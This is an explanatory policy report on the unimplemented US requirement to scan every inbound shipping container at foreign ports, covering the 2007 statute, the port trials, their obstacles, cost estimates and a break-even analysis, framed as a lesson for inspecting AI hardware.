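# The Unimplemented US Mandate to Scan Every Inbound Shipping Container, and What It Suggests for Inspecting AI Hardware

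## What did the 2007 law require?

A US law enacted in August 2007 bars shipping containers from entering the country by sea unless radiation detectors and an imaging machine scanned them at a foreign port before loading. Congress set a deadline of July 1, 2012. The rule is still in force as 6 U.S.C. § 982(b), *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which must enforce it, has never fully done so. DHS has repeatedly extended the deadline, and its customs agency, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), selects only a small share of containers for imaging, based on risk.

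The case is relevant to a newer problem, inspecting AI hardware. A company that runs a large fleet of AI servers and network switches may fear that somebody has secretly altered the hardware or firmware (the low-level software built into a device) in a few of them. It can inspect every unit or only some. Congress faced the same choice with containers and chose to inspect all of them before anyone had shown that ports could do it. Nearly two decades of audits, cost estimates and trial reports now document what followed.

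### The threat Congress had in mind

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the fear was that terrorists would use a container to bring in a weapon of mass destruction, above all a nuclear one. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the rule's main sponsors, described the scenario in the House debate (Congressional Record, 2007). Al Qaeda would obtain a weapon somewhere in the former Soviet Union, move it to a foreign port, and ship it to New York, Long Beach or Boston. The bomb would go off while the container was still in the hold. An inspection on the American dock would come too late to prevent this, so the sponsors insisted on inspecting containers at foreign ports.

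The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Supply Chain Security* (2009) that CBP considered such an attack fairly unlikely. The report also cited studies that put the cost of an attack on a US port anywhere from $58 billion to $1 trillion. The highest estimate is about seventeen times the lowest, so the size of the loss was uncertain, though even the lowest estimate was enormous.

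Shipping containers are hard to police. A factory packs and closes the container, a truck or train takes it to a port, and it may wait on the dock for days before a ship collects it. Some containers change ships on the way, which is called transshipment. Everyone who handles a container has a chance to put something in it. When it arrives, the customs officer has only a closed container and a manifest, the list of contents that came with the shipment.

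The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, put the inbound volume at about 12 million containers a year in its 2016 report *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*. That is roughly 33,000 a day, from 453 foreign ports in 130 countries. GAO had earlier counted 9.8 million containers from 611 foreign ports in fiscal year 2008. The port counts come from different years and may not measure the same things, but by either count the rule would require equipment, staff and permission in several hundred places outside US control.

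### Screening, scanning and physical examination

People in this debate often use "screening" and "scanning" as if they were the same word. The law does not. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code, screening is a review of information about goods, such as the manifest, to judge how much of a threat they pose. Nobody has to go near the container. Scanning means using imaging equipment, radiation detectors or both to capture data about a container, without opening it. A "search" means opening the container, unloading it and looking at what is inside. (The usual plain name for that last step is physical examination. The statute, confusingly, uses "examination" for an inspection with imaging and detection technology.)

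The distinction between screening and scanning matters because computers were already screening every container by 2007, and the dispute was over scanning. When House and Senate negotiators agreed on the new rule that July, Nancy Pelosi's office (2007) announced a requirement for "100 percent screening", and several members said the same on the floor. A listener could easily have missed that scanning was the new requirement.

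Scanning under the 2007 law takes two kinds of machine. The first, a radiation portal monitor, is a drive-through detector, typically a pair of tall panels with a truck lane between them. Sensors in the panels pick up gamma rays, and in many models neutrons, coming from the cargo, without sending anything into it. The monitor raises an alarm when the reading is far enough above natural background radiation. Harmless goods such as ceramic tiles and some fertilizers can trigger alarms because they are slightly radioactive. A smuggler can also wrap a source in lead or another dense material, which absorbs much of the radiation before it reaches the sensors. This shielding works rather well for the highly enriched uranium used in bombs because its radiation is weak.

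An imaging machine passes X-rays or gamma rays through the closed container and records how much comes out on the other side, so dense objects show up as dark shapes. The image shows shape and density but does not directly measure radioactivity. An officer has to look at it and notice anything wrong, such as a dark block in a load of clothing.

Each machine can detect what the other might miss. Lead that hides a bomb from the portal monitor is dense, and the imaging machine is good at finding dense objects. The early sponsors had this pairing in mind. A 2006 press release from Jerrold Nadler's office, *Transportation Committee Passes Nadler-Oberstar Amendment to Scan 100% of Shipping Containers*, describes scanning for "radiation and density". In the U.S. Code section on port trials, Congress also told DHS to report how well the combined system detected both shielded and unshielded nuclear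 material. The combined system can still miss a shielded bomb, because one more dense object may not stand out in a container full of engine blocks.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Report to Congress on Integrated Scanning System Pilots* describes how the two machines worked together. Each container passed through both, a camera system read the number painted on its side, and software linked the radiation reading and the scan image to that number. CBP officers reviewed this record alongside the shipping data they already held and decided whether to ask the host country to inspect the container more closely before loading.

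### Section 982, clause by clause

Subsection (a), which dates from 2006, describes risk targeting. DHS must use data to screen every container that arrives from abroad at a US seaport and identify the high-risk ones. It must then scan or search each high-risk container before it leaves the port. Only a fraction of containers therefore need scanning, and the machines can be in the United States.

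Subsection (b), the 2007 rule, bars any container loaded on a ship abroad from entering the United States, "directly or via a foreign port", unless both imaging equipment and radiation detectors scanned it abroad before loading. Subsection (b) requires both types of equipment, although the general definition of "scan" accepts either. The words "via a foreign port" extend the rule to transshipped containers, which may never pass through the gates of the last port they visit. The rule does not mention risk. As GAO pointed out, it puts the scan before CBP's assessment of a container's risk, whereas earlier programs used that assessment to decide what to scan.

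Because to scan means to "capture data", a container arguably satisfies the wording of subsection (b) once two machines have recorded it, even if nobody looks at the result. This seems to have drawn little comment, and everyone in Congress probably assumed that a person would study the images. But a mandate to inspect everything is only as strong as the test it requires, and the subsection names the equipment without setting a minimum sensitivity (the chance that the test flags a container that really does hold a weapon). It also doesn't say what must follow an alarm, and it leaves technical and operating standards to DHS.

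The remaining paragraphs of subsection (b) cover timing and exceptions. The rule applies to containers loaded on or after July 1, 2012, or an earlier date if DHS sets one based on lessons from the port trials. DHS may extend the date for one or more ports, two years at a time, by certifying that at least two of six listed obstacles exist. Military cargo is exempt. DHS must also keep its actions within US trade obligations and consistent with the framework of the World Customs Organization, the intergovernmental body for customs administrations. This last requirement is in some tension with the scanning mandate. Senior CBP officials and trading partners told GAO that scanning every container departs from the risk-based approach that CBP had built on international standards.

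In 2018 Congress still treated the job as unfinished. A note under section 982 in the U.S. Code requires DHS to request proposals for better scanning technology at domestic ports at least once every five years until "full-scale implementation". The note is muddled, because it uses the title of subsection (b) but describes the contents of subsection (a).

### From readiness tests to a deadline

Less than a year earlier, Congress had required only trials of container scanning. The Security and Accountability for Every Port Act, or SAFE Port Act, which became law on October 13, 2006, ordered trials at three foreign ports with different levels of traffic. Within a year, each port was to scan every US-bound container loaded there, send the images to American officials and resolve every radiation alarm. DHS would then report on what it had learned, including the effect on processing speed and the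 cost of expansion.

The 2006 act also looked ahead to scanning everywhere. U.S. Customs and Border Protection reprints the passage, which told DHS to deploy scanning systems for all inbound containers "as soon as possible, but not before" the systems had passed a set of tests:

- They had to meet the requirements set for the trials.
- They needed a false alarm rate (the share of harmless containers flagged) low enough for commercial use.
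- Ports overseas had to be able to install and run them.
- They had to work with existing systems.
- They could not significantly slow trade.
- They had to alert trained staff automatically to questionable cargo.

The act set no date. If the technology failed any one test, deployment waited.

The 2007 amendment, part of the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, kept versions of most of the tests on that list but made them grounds for delay. The 2006 text required DHS to show that scanning worked before the requirement took effect, whereas the 2007 text puts the requirement into effect on a fixed date unless DHS shows Congress that scanning does not work on at least two counts.

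President George W. Bush signed the amendment on August 3, 2007. The trials that were supposed to inform its deadline did not begin full operation at the three ports until October 12. CBP officials told GAO that the new act changed their work from testing whether full scanning was feasible to carrying out its first phase. The change apparently confused even the agency, whose report on the trials presents the 2006 criteria as the law "as amended" and then, a page later, sets out the 2007 rule that had replaced them.

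### The sponsors' case

The idea came from the Sail Only if Scanned Act, which Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat whose district included the World Trade Center, introduced in March 2006 with James Oberstar of Minnesota. FreightWaves' *House approves SAFE Port bill* reported that the House rejected a version of it that spring on a party-line vote. In remarks in the Congressional Record (2006), Rush Holt of New Jersey pointed to two very busy terminals in Hong Kong that had scanned every container entering by truck since January 2005, which he took as proof that full scanning need not slow trade. The terminals were decent evidence that trucks could keep moving, but much weaker evidence for the whole proposal, because they scanned only containers that came through the truck gates and stored the images in case customs officers wanted to see them.

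After Democrats won control of Congress, the proposal returned in the first bill of the new session. In January, Nadler explained in the Congressional Record (2007) that the House version would give large ports three years to comply and small ports five, and would require a tamper-proof seal on every container. The final text set the same deadline for all ports and added the power to extend it, and subsection (b) does not mention seals.

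Nadler's central argument was that if CBP inspected the high-risk containers, terrorists would put the bomb in a low-risk one. In the July debate in the Congressional Record, he went further and said "there is no such thing as the low-risk container". He argued that even the most reliable shipper in the world depends on a truck driver, and that someone could swap a television set for a bomb while the driver stopped for lunch. By his count, CBP inspected 6 percent of 12 million containers. Nita Lowey of New York added, without giving a figure, that the cost per container was minimal compared with the value of the goods and nothing compared with the cost of a nuclear explosion.

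Nadler had a good argument against any system that trusts a shipper's reputation, but John Mica, a Florida Republican, made nearly the same argument against scanning. He told the House that a container can sit on the dock for days or weeks after the scan, and a dock worker can get into it. A scan at the port gate would catch anything added at the lunch stop but not after the scan, which is presumably why Nadler had wanted the seals.

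In the Senate, Susan Collins of Maine, the senior Republican on the homeland security committee, objected on other grounds. According to the Congressional Record (2007), she called the rule impractical for about 11 million containers a year and warned that it would cause backlogs and divert resources from high-risk cargo. She refused to sign the negotiators' report because of the rule. Joseph Lieberman, the committee's chairman, defended the rule as a sensible balance because DHS could extend the deadline if conditions important to the economy were not met.

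The Senate passed the bill 85 to 8 on July 26, 2007, and the House passed it 371 to 40 the next day. Those margins are weak evidence of support for scanning, because the bill ran to some 900 pages and also paid for emergency radios, transit security and much else. Collins voted for it, as did Michael McCaul of Texas, who thought full scanning unrealistic but took comfort in the exceptions. The bill's title is also misleading, because the 9/11 Commission had never recommended scanning every container, as Nadler conceded on the floor.

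Wally Herger, a California Republican who also supported the bill, asked who would pay for the scanning, inside and outside the United States. GAO found that the law doesn't specify who is to conduct the scans or who is to pay for the equipment, its operation and its upkeep. The 2006 text required DHS to work with foreign partners to deploy the systems, but the 2007 text bars unscanned containers from entering without making anyone responsible for scanning them. Congress could not require foreign ports to take part. It could only threaten to turn away their cargo, much of which American companies had ordered.

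## What happened when foreign ports tried to scan every container?

The port trials that Congress ordered in 2006 became the Secure Freight Initiative, which DHS announced that December with the Departments of Energy and State. Seven ports agreed to take part: Qasim in Pakistan, Puerto Cortés in Honduras, Southampton in England, Hong Kong, Busan in South Korea, Salalah in Oman, and Singapore. Singapore withdrew before scanning anything, and Salalah never started. When GAO audited the program in 2009, none of the other five had scanned all of its US-bound containers, and Hong Kong and Busan had averaged no more than one in twenty.

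### Who volunteered

To find volunteers, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) talked first to terminal operators, the companies that run the docks, and then to their governments. This produced the three ports that the 2006 act required: Qasim, Puerto Cortés and Southampton. According to MarineLink, DP World of Dubai managed both Qasim and Southampton. DP World had offered to take part at Southampton, the British government wrote in a submission attached to CBP's report on the trials. The British called the port an ideal test bed. It was fairly small, most of its containers came by truck, and its regular customers already used a booking system that spread out their arrivals. The features that made Southampton a good place to start a trial are also reasons to be careful about applying the results to other ports.

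CBP added the other four ports to test the system at bigger or more complicated places. The main complication was transshipment. Port officials told GAO that transshipped containers made up about 50 percent of US-bound containers at Hong Kong, 87 percent at Singapore and 99 percent at Salalah.

US officials planned to scan only some containers at these harder ports, so a low percentage there was partly intended. On the day of the 2006 announcement, they said they would scan all US-bound containers at the first three ports but only some at Salalah, Singapore and a single terminal in Busan, according to an Associated Press story in Dawn, *US to scan six overseas ports for radiation*. Hong Kong joined the following year on similar terms.

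The host governments also thought they had agreed to something temporary. Britain signed up for six months to help the US find out whether full scanning was workable. Congress passed the 2007 mandate before the trial had begun, and the British complained that they were now helping with a policy that the US would impose "irrespective of the evidence". Singapore wanted all the equipment removed after six months, while CBP had come to treat the trials as a beginning.

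### How a scan worked

At the three original ports, the machines stood at or near the truck gates. The combined record for each container was encrypted and sent to a CBP data center in the United States, and an officer could view it on a single screen. This part of the program worked well. GAO staff visited a CBP center in Virginia and watched officers review scans from Qasim, in Pakistan, with live video of the trucks. CBP had to review Qasim's scans remotely because the State Department, for security reasons, would not let American staff live there. Pakistani customs officers and local employees of the US embassy did any physical examinations.

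Scanning a container took three to five minutes, including an officer's review of the image. If a radiation alarm needed a closer check, identifying the radioactive material with a handheld device took another five to ten minutes. At the first three ports these delays hardly mattered, because containers usually waited days for their ship. Southampton handled record volumes during the trial without shipping delays. The British government, which opposed the mandate, conceded that if the scans had slowed traffic, "nobody appears to have noticed".

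False alarms were also less of a problem than planners had feared. At Southampton, they expected harmless goods to set off the radiation monitors about 6 percent of the time. By March 2008, more than 90,000 containers, most of them not bound for the United States, had passed through the monitors and set off about 1,100 alarms, a rate of 1.2 percent. Staff resolved nearly all of these within minutes by checking what the container was supposed to hold. They had calibrated the monitors for the goods that usually came through the port, so another port might not do as well. But Hong Kong's rate was similar in the first weeks of its trial, when 2,416 containers produced 33 alarms, all caused by background radiation or harmless goods such as ceramics and granite.

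These rates are for the radiation monitors only. The imaging machines had no automatic alarm, so a trained officer had to look at every image, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection expected this to become a serious problem at busier ports. The agency couldn't say exactly how long each review took. Even at one minute per image, reviewing the roughly 33,000 containers that leave for the United States each day would take 550 hours of officers' time.

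The trials found no weapons or material for making one. Southampton did find a container of scrap metal contaminated with radioactive cobalt-60, which was a safety hazard and wasn't going to the United States. The absence of weapons finds is little evidence of how well the system worked, since there was probably nothing to find. CBP told Congress that each component had met its detection specifications but that nobody had tested the whole system together. The trials therefore measured how many containers went through the machines, but not how sensitive the combined system was.

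### The results

GAO compiled the average share of US-bound containers that each port scanned. The figures cover November 2007 to May 2009 for the first three ports, February 2008 to April 2009 for Hong Kong, and only April and May 2009 for Busan.

| Port | US-bound containers, fiscal 2008 | Share of all US-bound containers | Scanned for radiation | Scanned with imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasim | 29,191 | 0.3% | 85% | 86% |
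| Puerto Cortés | 188,438 | 1.9% | 76% | 78% |
| Southampton | 20,687 | 0.2% | 54% | 56% |
| Hong Kong | 894,080 | 9.2% | 3% | 3% |
| Busan | 720,582 | 7.4% | 5% | 5% |
| Salalah | 55,053 | 0.6% | not started | not started |

The three ports that scanned most of their containers shipped 2.4 percent of the US-bound total, while the two that scanned almost none shipped 16.6 percent. At 2008 volumes, the five ports' scanning rates would cover about 13 percent of their combined traffic, and more than half of those scans would come from Puerto Cortés.

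Port size doesn't fully explain which ports in the table managed to scan their containers. Puerto Cortés shipped nine times as many US-bound containers as Southampton and scanned a much larger share of them. Salalah shipped fewer than a third as many as Puerto Cortés and never started scanning. The more likely obstacle at Salalah was that nearly all of its containers arrived by sea.

### Why containers went unscanned

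A truck gate is a convenient place for a scanner because every truck has to pass through it. A transshipped container never does. A crane lifts it off one ship and stacks it, and another crane loads it onto the next ship, sometimes within hours. To scan it at the gate, the terminal has to truck it across the port and back. Southampton's operator said this would seriously disrupt the terminal.

At Southampton, the parties agreed on a compromise in which American staff would check transshipped containers with handheld radiation detectors in a separate part of the terminal. British customs had its own imaging machine nearby, but said privacy law allowed it to share an image with the Americans only if it had a specific reason for suspicion, such as a radiation alarm. So CBP would get images of only those containers that had already set off an alarm. This defeated the purpose of combining radiation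 detection with imaging, because a well-shielded bomb would have passed the handheld check and CBP would never have received an image of it.

Transshipped containers are easier to check for radiation than to image. At Freeport in the Bahamas, the Department of Energy had mounted radiation detectors on straddle carriers, the tall vehicles that lift and move containers around a yard. A US national laboratory also built mobile detectors for Salalah, although the port never began scanning operations. Nobody had equivalent equipment for imaging. CBP's acting commissioner told Congress in April 2009 that no proven technology could scan transshipped containers.

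Containers that came by rail had a similar problem. At Southampton they had to be on trucks to go through the scanners, and lifting each one onto a truck cost about $60. The terminal operator stopped paying for this in April 2008, and the scanning of rail containers stopped too. The port had too little rail traffic to justify separate scanners beside the tracks.

Even at the gate, many trucks did not go through the scanners. Imaging machines emit radiation, and drivers stay in their trucks during a drive-through scan. Some drivers in Hong Kong would have gone through more than once a day. Officials at five of the seven ports raised safety concerns. CBP responded with information and public meetings, but Hong Kong and Busan still insisted that imaging be voluntary. Voluntary imaging weakens inspection more than the share of missed trucks suggests, because a driver who is knowingly carrying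 a weapon can decline.

The machines also broke down. Southampton had only one imaging machine, the first of its model that the manufacturer had installed. Its compressor failed and took two days to fix. Then condensation in rainy weather ruined its particle accelerator, which took almost two weeks to replace. Heat caused problems at Qasim, but the port had spare equipment and could keep working during repairs. Hong Kong's system was out of action for 450 hours during its first 52 days, more than a third of the time. It ran properly after the manufacturer sent more technicians. Most of these failures look fixable with spare machines and better support, at extra cost.

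Other obstacles were specific to individual ports. British trucks can be nearly a foot taller than American ones, so engineers had to modify Southampton's imaging portal. They also had to build around a pond where endangered turtles lived. In Puerto Cortés, Honduras had bought its imaging machine before the program existed, and the software at first could not match some of the machine's images with the radiation readings.

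Some scans produced unusable images. GAO staff saw trucks in Hong Kong drive through the imaging machine too fast to produce a clear picture. CBP officers at Long Beach, California, showed them unreadable images from other ports in the program, including one that missed a third of the container. If CBP considered such a container risky, officers would have to scan it again in the United States. GAO did not report how often this happened. Unless CBP left bad images out of its counts, the percentages in the table overstate the share of containers an officer could properly assess.

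It could also be hard to tell which containers to scan. Carriers had to send CBP their cargo data 24 hours before loading, but containers often reached the port days earlier. An officer looking at a scan might not yet know what was inside or even whether the container was going to the United States. In Puerto Cortés, Honduran customs staff sorted the containers using paper documents. At another port, the terminal operator stopped identifying US-bound containers to CBP for about two months.

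Finally, the program depended on officers who had other duties. Britain put 11 staff-years into the Southampton trial, and its customs service said this took officers away from stopping illegal drugs and cigarettes. Britain withdrew its officers in April 2008, when the agreed six months ended, less than six weeks after the workaround for transshipped containers had begun. CBP officers stayed and ran the scanners with the terminal operator. But only the host country's officials may open a container, and the Americans at Southampton told GAO that physical examinations had become harder to arrange. In Puerto Cortés, crime on the road to the port limited CBP officers to daytime shifts, six days a week.

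### How much of this was technical failure?

Hong Kong's figures help separate some of these causes. The port shipped 894,080 containers to the United States in fiscal 2008, or about 110,000 every 45 days on average. According to the Hong Kong government's submission, 8,029 US-bound containers came through the one gate in the trial in the 45 days from January 11 to February 24, 2008, about 7 percent of the port's US-bound traffic. Drivers took 2,416 of them, or 30 percent, through the scanner. The trial therefore scanned about 2 percent of the port's US-bound containers, close to the 3 percent that GAO reported for the full trial.

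This calculation is rough because it applies a yearly average to a few weeks in winter, but the equipment worked properly throughout those weeks. Nearly all of the shortfall came from placing the scanner at one gate in one of the port's nine terminals and letting drivers choose whether to use it. Busan also allowed scanning at only one of its eight terminals and made it voluntary. The two ports' low scanning rates are weak evidence that the machines could not handle a large port's traffic, because they were never given that much traffic to scan.

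CBP officials told GAO that officers had already identified most of the containers scanned at Hong Kong and Busan, the two largest ports, as high-risk under an older program. If the officials were right, full scanning itself contributed almost nothing at those ports. But their account is hard to reconcile with Hong Kong's own figures for early 2008, when voluntary passage through the gate scanner accounted for most of the 3 percent scanning rate.

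These ports might not have been able to scan everything even if they had agreed to. They refused partly because of layout and cost. Hong Kong officials said that the equipment, the construction and the loss of efficiency would make scanning at all their terminals unworkable. Singapore projected that scanning would slow its port, which depends on moving containers from ship to ship very quickly. Nobody tested these predictions, and the ports had an interest in making them because they compete on speed, but CBP thought Singapore's concern was reasonable. The British pointed out that the German port of Bremerhaven sent fifteen times as many containers to the United States as Southampton did, and would need more scanners, more officers and more of its expensive land.

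Southampton's result is harder to explain. The British said that most of the port's traffic came by truck, with little rail or transshipment, yet over the whole period the imaging machine did not scan 44 percent of US-bound containers. Breakdowns, rail and transshipment must account for some of that, but GAO could not find out how much, because CBP's systems could not break the scans down by whether a container had come by truck, train or ship. This was a serious flaw in a feasibility trial, because how a container reaches the port was probably the most important variable.

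### "Largely unproven"

CBP concluded in 2008 that scanning every US-bound container was possible "on a limited scale", in places with a cooperative government, low volumes, few transshipped containers and the United States paying most of the bill. It doubted that most ports met those conditions. GAO found in 2009 that the feasibility of full scanning remained "largely unproven". It also criticized CBP for never analyzing, as the 2006 act required, whether the system could be extended to other ports. CBP replied that the trials themselves were that analysis. GAO disagreed, and it had a point, because CBP had listed the difficulties at seven ports without estimating what it would take to overcome them at six hundred.

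Opponents of the mandate treated the GAO audit as a stronger verdict than it was. *100 Percent Cargo Container Scanning*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, summarized the audit under the heading "GAO Says No". GAO had recommended further study, including a cost-benefit analysis that could have supported or undercut the mandate. Still, "unproven" was a damaging finding for a law that had already set a deadline, and DHS would cite the same difficulties to justify extending it.

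The program shrank after that. Hong Kong's trial ended on schedule on April 30, 2009, and neither side wanted to renew it. Hong Kong officials told GAO that they saw no benefit to their port's security. CBP's statistics also had not shown that scanned containers cleared American customs any faster, which exporters had hoped for. By February 2012, CBP had cut the program from six ports to one, according to GAO.

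Of the foreign ports that tried to scan every container, only Port Qasim continued, and it eventually seems to have reached 100 percent. FreightWaves' *CSI's evolution*, which cites figures from fiscal 2013, describes Qasim as the only port in the world that inspected every US-bound container before loading. According to DHS, it had scanned more than 44,700 in the previous year. That is impressive for a port with extreme heat and no resident American staff, but it is only about 0.4 percent of the containers that enter the United States in a year.

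Qasim, the one port that came to meet the 2007 standard, had help that other ports lacked. Pakistan's government paid to build the inspection site, waived taxes on the equipment and supplied enough staff. CBP kept scanning there because it considered Pakistan a place where terrorists might well tamper with a container.

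## What would scanning everything have cost, and who would have paid?

CBO estimated in 2016 that scanning every US-bound container at foreign ports would cost $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years. CBP was on course to spend about $1.3 billion over the same period to image 5 percent of containers after they reached the United States. Congress had not decided who would pay the extra cost, and the foreign governments involved did not want to pay it.

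### CBO's five options

CBO estimated the cost of two ways of meeting the mandate and three cheaper ways of imaging more containers at American ports. It used 2015 dollars and assumed container traffic would grow 2.5 percent a year.

| Option | What CBP or its partners would inspect | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 5 percent of containers imaged at US ports | about $1.3 billion |
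| 1 | All containers scanned at all 453 foreign ports | $22–32 billion ($150–220 per container) |
| 2 | All containers scanned at the 121 busiest foreign ports | $12–22 billion ($80–150 per container) |
| 3 | 10 percent imaged at US ports | $1–2 billion extra |
| 4 | All containers imaged at all 74 US ports | $4–8 billion extra |
| 5 | All containers imaged at the 32 busiest US ports, which receive 99.7 percent of them | $4–7 billion extra |

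For the first two options, the high estimate assumes that CBP keeps its current procedures and equipment, while the low estimate assumes faster procedures or new technology.

Much of the cost comes from the number of ports covered. Option 1 covers 332 more ports than Option 2, but those ports load only 3 percent of the containers, an average of about three a day per port. Including them adds about $10 billion, or roughly $2,500 for each container they ship. Nita Lowey's claim that the cost was minimal compared with the value of the goods is reasonable if it costs $150 to scan a container of electronics, but not if it costs $2,500 to scan a container of onions.

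Option 2 avoids this expense by making shippers at the small ports send their containers through a larger one. Officials from the World Bank and the World Customs Organization told GAO that such detours would raise shipping costs and hurt developing economies and small ports most. In June 2009, Ecuador, Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Uruguay and Cuba jointly opposed the mandate for this reason. Higher freight charges in countries with small ports would therefore offset part of the $10 billion saving.

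Imaging every container at American ports, as in Option 4, would add only about a fifth to a quarter as much cost as Option 1. The comparison slightly favors Option 4 because US ports already had radiation detectors and needed only the imaging machines. By April 2009, about 98 percent of arriving containers were passing through those detectors. Installing scanners in the United States can also require other construction. CBO's *S. 1822* (2023), a cost estimate for a bill on scanning vehicles at land border crossings, put the authorized spending at $1.6 billion through 2028, and CBP expected many crossings to need roadwork and new facilities before it could install large scanners. The bigger drawback of Option 4 is that a bomb could go off in an American port before anyone scanned it, which is what the mandate's sponsors most wanted to prevent.

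CBO's cost estimates for the first two options apply only if more than a hundred countries agree to take part. CBO did not study whether foreign governments and port operators would refuse.

The same estimates suggest that inspecting a sample costs less in total but more per container than inspecting everything. Existing practice costs roughly $190 per container imaged. Doubling the imaged share would cost $150 to $300 per additional container, while imaging every container at US ports would cost $30 to $60 per additional container. These figures are rough divisions based on about 134 million containers over the decade. Sampling probably costs more per container because workers have to find each selected container, move it to the scanner and bring it back, whereas a drive-through scanner can stand on a route that every truck already takes.

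### Machine time and queues

The scanning itself would take little machine time. At four minutes per container, the middle of the range in the port trials, scanning 12 million containers a year would take 800,000 hours. About 91 machines running nonstop could do that.

CBP's estimate was far higher. In December 2008 it reported that full scanning would take roughly 2,100 lanes at $9.7 million each, or about $20 billion to set up. With that many lanes, each would be in use about 4 percent of the time. CBP told GAO that the estimate, which excluded the cost of running the lanes, was rough. DHS later used a figure of $16.8 billion for equipment. This is probably the basis for the $16 billion for nearly 700 ports that Janet Napolitano, then Secretary of Homeland Security, cited in 2012, according to the blog emptywheel.

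Most of this capacity would sit idle because containers arrive unevenly. A small port would need a whole machine even for three containers a day, and a large port would need enough lanes for its busiest hours.

Bakshi, Flynn and Gans (2011), in *Estimating the Operational Impact of Container Inspections at International Ports*, simulated inspections at two of the world's biggest container terminals, labeled A and B. The terminals supplied the arrival and departure times of every container over one month in autumn 2006, more than 900,000 records. US-bound containers made up 13 percent of traffic at Terminal A and 31 percent at Terminal B. In the simulation, each container arrived at its real time and then had to pass through an inspection. The researchers counted it as delayed if the inspection finished after the container had actually left the terminal.

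The first simulation covered the method CBP already used at foreign ports, in which officers pick out suspicious containers from shipping data. During the 24 hours before loading, a crane pulls each suspicious container out of the stack and a truck takes it to an inspection site. Officers there check it with handheld radiation detectors and a high-energy X-ray machine. Each inspection takes 20 minutes on average, so one station can handle at most about 72 containers a day.

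With one station, Terminal A could inspect 4 percent of its US-bound containers with almost no delays. At 5 percent, about one in six of the inspected containers missed its loading time, by an average of nearly seven hours. At 7 percent, more than 99 percent of them missed it. Terminal B had more US-bound traffic, and the same thing happened there at only 2 percent. Delays tend to grow this sharply when a station has almost no spare time, because the backlog from one busy morning never clears and every later container joins the end of it. A second station roughly doubled the share of containers each terminal could inspect.

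The researchers then simulated a drive-through system at the truck gate and the quayside. Every arriving container, whatever its destination, passed through a radiation portal monitor and an X-ray machine, which took 25 seconds. About 6 percent set off an alarm and went through a second pair of machines, which took 90 seconds on average. The simulated terminals had nine lanes for the first check and one for the second. At Terminal A, no US-bound container missed its loading time, but about 2,500 other containers did. All of them had spent less than six hours in the terminal.

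The average queue at Terminal A's gate was less than one truck, but at the worst moment of the month it reached 145. These peaks depended heavily on the number of lanes. With three lanes, the queue exceeded 161 trucks 1 percent of the time. A fourth lane, costing about $4.25 million, lowered that threshold to 15 trucks.

The older method cost $109 per inspected container at Terminal A, while the drive-through system cost about $3 per container, including the second check. Much of the saving comes from spreading the cost of the machines over all the terminal's traffic. If American importers paid for the whole system, they would pay about $23 per US-bound container at Terminal A and $8 at Terminal B. Both figures are far below CBO's figure of $80 to $150 for the busiest foreign ports.

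The simulation is good evidence that a large terminal could scan every container without delaying its ships, but its cost estimates look optimistic. The 25-second scan depends on software to decide whether an image is suspicious, and the port trials had no such software. Officers could review the images instead, after the trucks had driven on so that the lanes stayed clear. But each terminal handles 500 to 600 containers an hour, so even at one minute per image, it would need about nine officers reviewing images around the clock.

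Bakshi and colleagues also took their inspection times and equipment prices from one security consultant, a former manager at Sandia National Laboratories. They left out the cost of land and assumed that scanning would not worsen congestion elsewhere in the terminal. Ports had little experience of scanning at the quayside, where five of the nine lanes were. RAND's *Revisiting 100% Inspection* (2012), a commentary from the American research organization, cites Flynn and his colleagues as showing that global container inspection is possible. Two very large terminals are weak evidence for that claim, since neither resembles a port that ships three containers a day.

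The commentary's stronger argument is that full inspection would cost far more than the equipment, because companies might change the ports they use and the countries they buy from. A working document from the European Commission, which opposed the mandate, tried to quantify such effects. According to SupplyChainBrain, it estimated that European ports would have to spend €430 million on construction and more than €200 million a year on operations, and hire 2,200 extra staff. It put the total loss worldwide at €17 billion. That total is about 40 times the construction cost and must consist largely of indirect effects, which are much harder to estimate.

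Any real delay could cost more than the scanning. *Securing the Containerized Supply Chain* (Bakshi and Gans 2010) puts the cost of a day's delay at about 0.5 percent of a container's value. For trade as a whole, Bakshi and Gans calculated that financing one extra day of inventory would cost $174 million a year. The National Association of Manufacturers, an industry lobby group, put the cost of a day's delay at $5.67 billion a year when it objected to a different customs rule. Adding the first figure would hardly change CBO's estimate for Option 1 of $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion a year, while adding the second would roughly triple it.

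### The break-even

These costs are hard to weigh against the benefits because nobody knows how likely the attack is. In *Evaluating the Viability of 100 Per Cent Container Inspection at America's Ports* (2005), Martonosi, Ortiz and Willis instead calculated how likely an attack would have to be to justify the extra cost of scanning every container entering the United States. They concluded that scanning was worthwhile only if the likelihood of an attack or the damage from it was quite high. Even then, the cost of land and labor could make it impractical unless the machines improved significantly.

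Wermuth and Riley cited this research to a House subcommittee in *The Strategic Challenge of Border Security* (2007), five months before the mandate became law. They advised Congress to first compare full inspection with other uses of the money, such as hiring 6,000 more Border Patrol agents, and pointed out that nobody had evaluated most of the alternatives.

CBO's later estimates make it possible to do the same kind of calculation for scanning at foreign ports. Scanning pays for itself if

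fall in the yearly probability of an attack × loss from an attack ≥ yearly cost of scanning.

The studies that GAO cited put the loss at $58 billion to $1 trillion. With the yearly cost of Option 1, the required fall in probability is:

| Loss from an attack | Scanning costs $2.2 billion a year | Scanning costs $3.2 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $58 billion | 3.8 percentage points | 5.5 percentage points |
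| $1 trillion | 0.22 percentage points | 0.32 percentage points |

Scanning would have to prevent about one attack every 450 years at the low end, and one every 18 years at the high end. Attacks would have to be at least this likely without scanning, and twice as likely if scanning stopped only half of them. The reduction in attacks is measured against the existing system, which already checks every container for radiation once it reaches the United States.

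The comparison depends more on which estimate of loss is used than on which estimate of cost. The $58 billion estimate comes from a 2002 war game by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Cargo-Screening Clog*, that loss followed from an indicated threat, without an actual attack. If so, it mainly reflects the damage from a scare, and scanning might not prevent it, because finding a real bomb in a container at a foreign port could shut American ports just as quickly. The $1 trillion estimate comes from a 2006 RAND study of a catastrophic attack, which is closer to what the mandate's sponsors feared.

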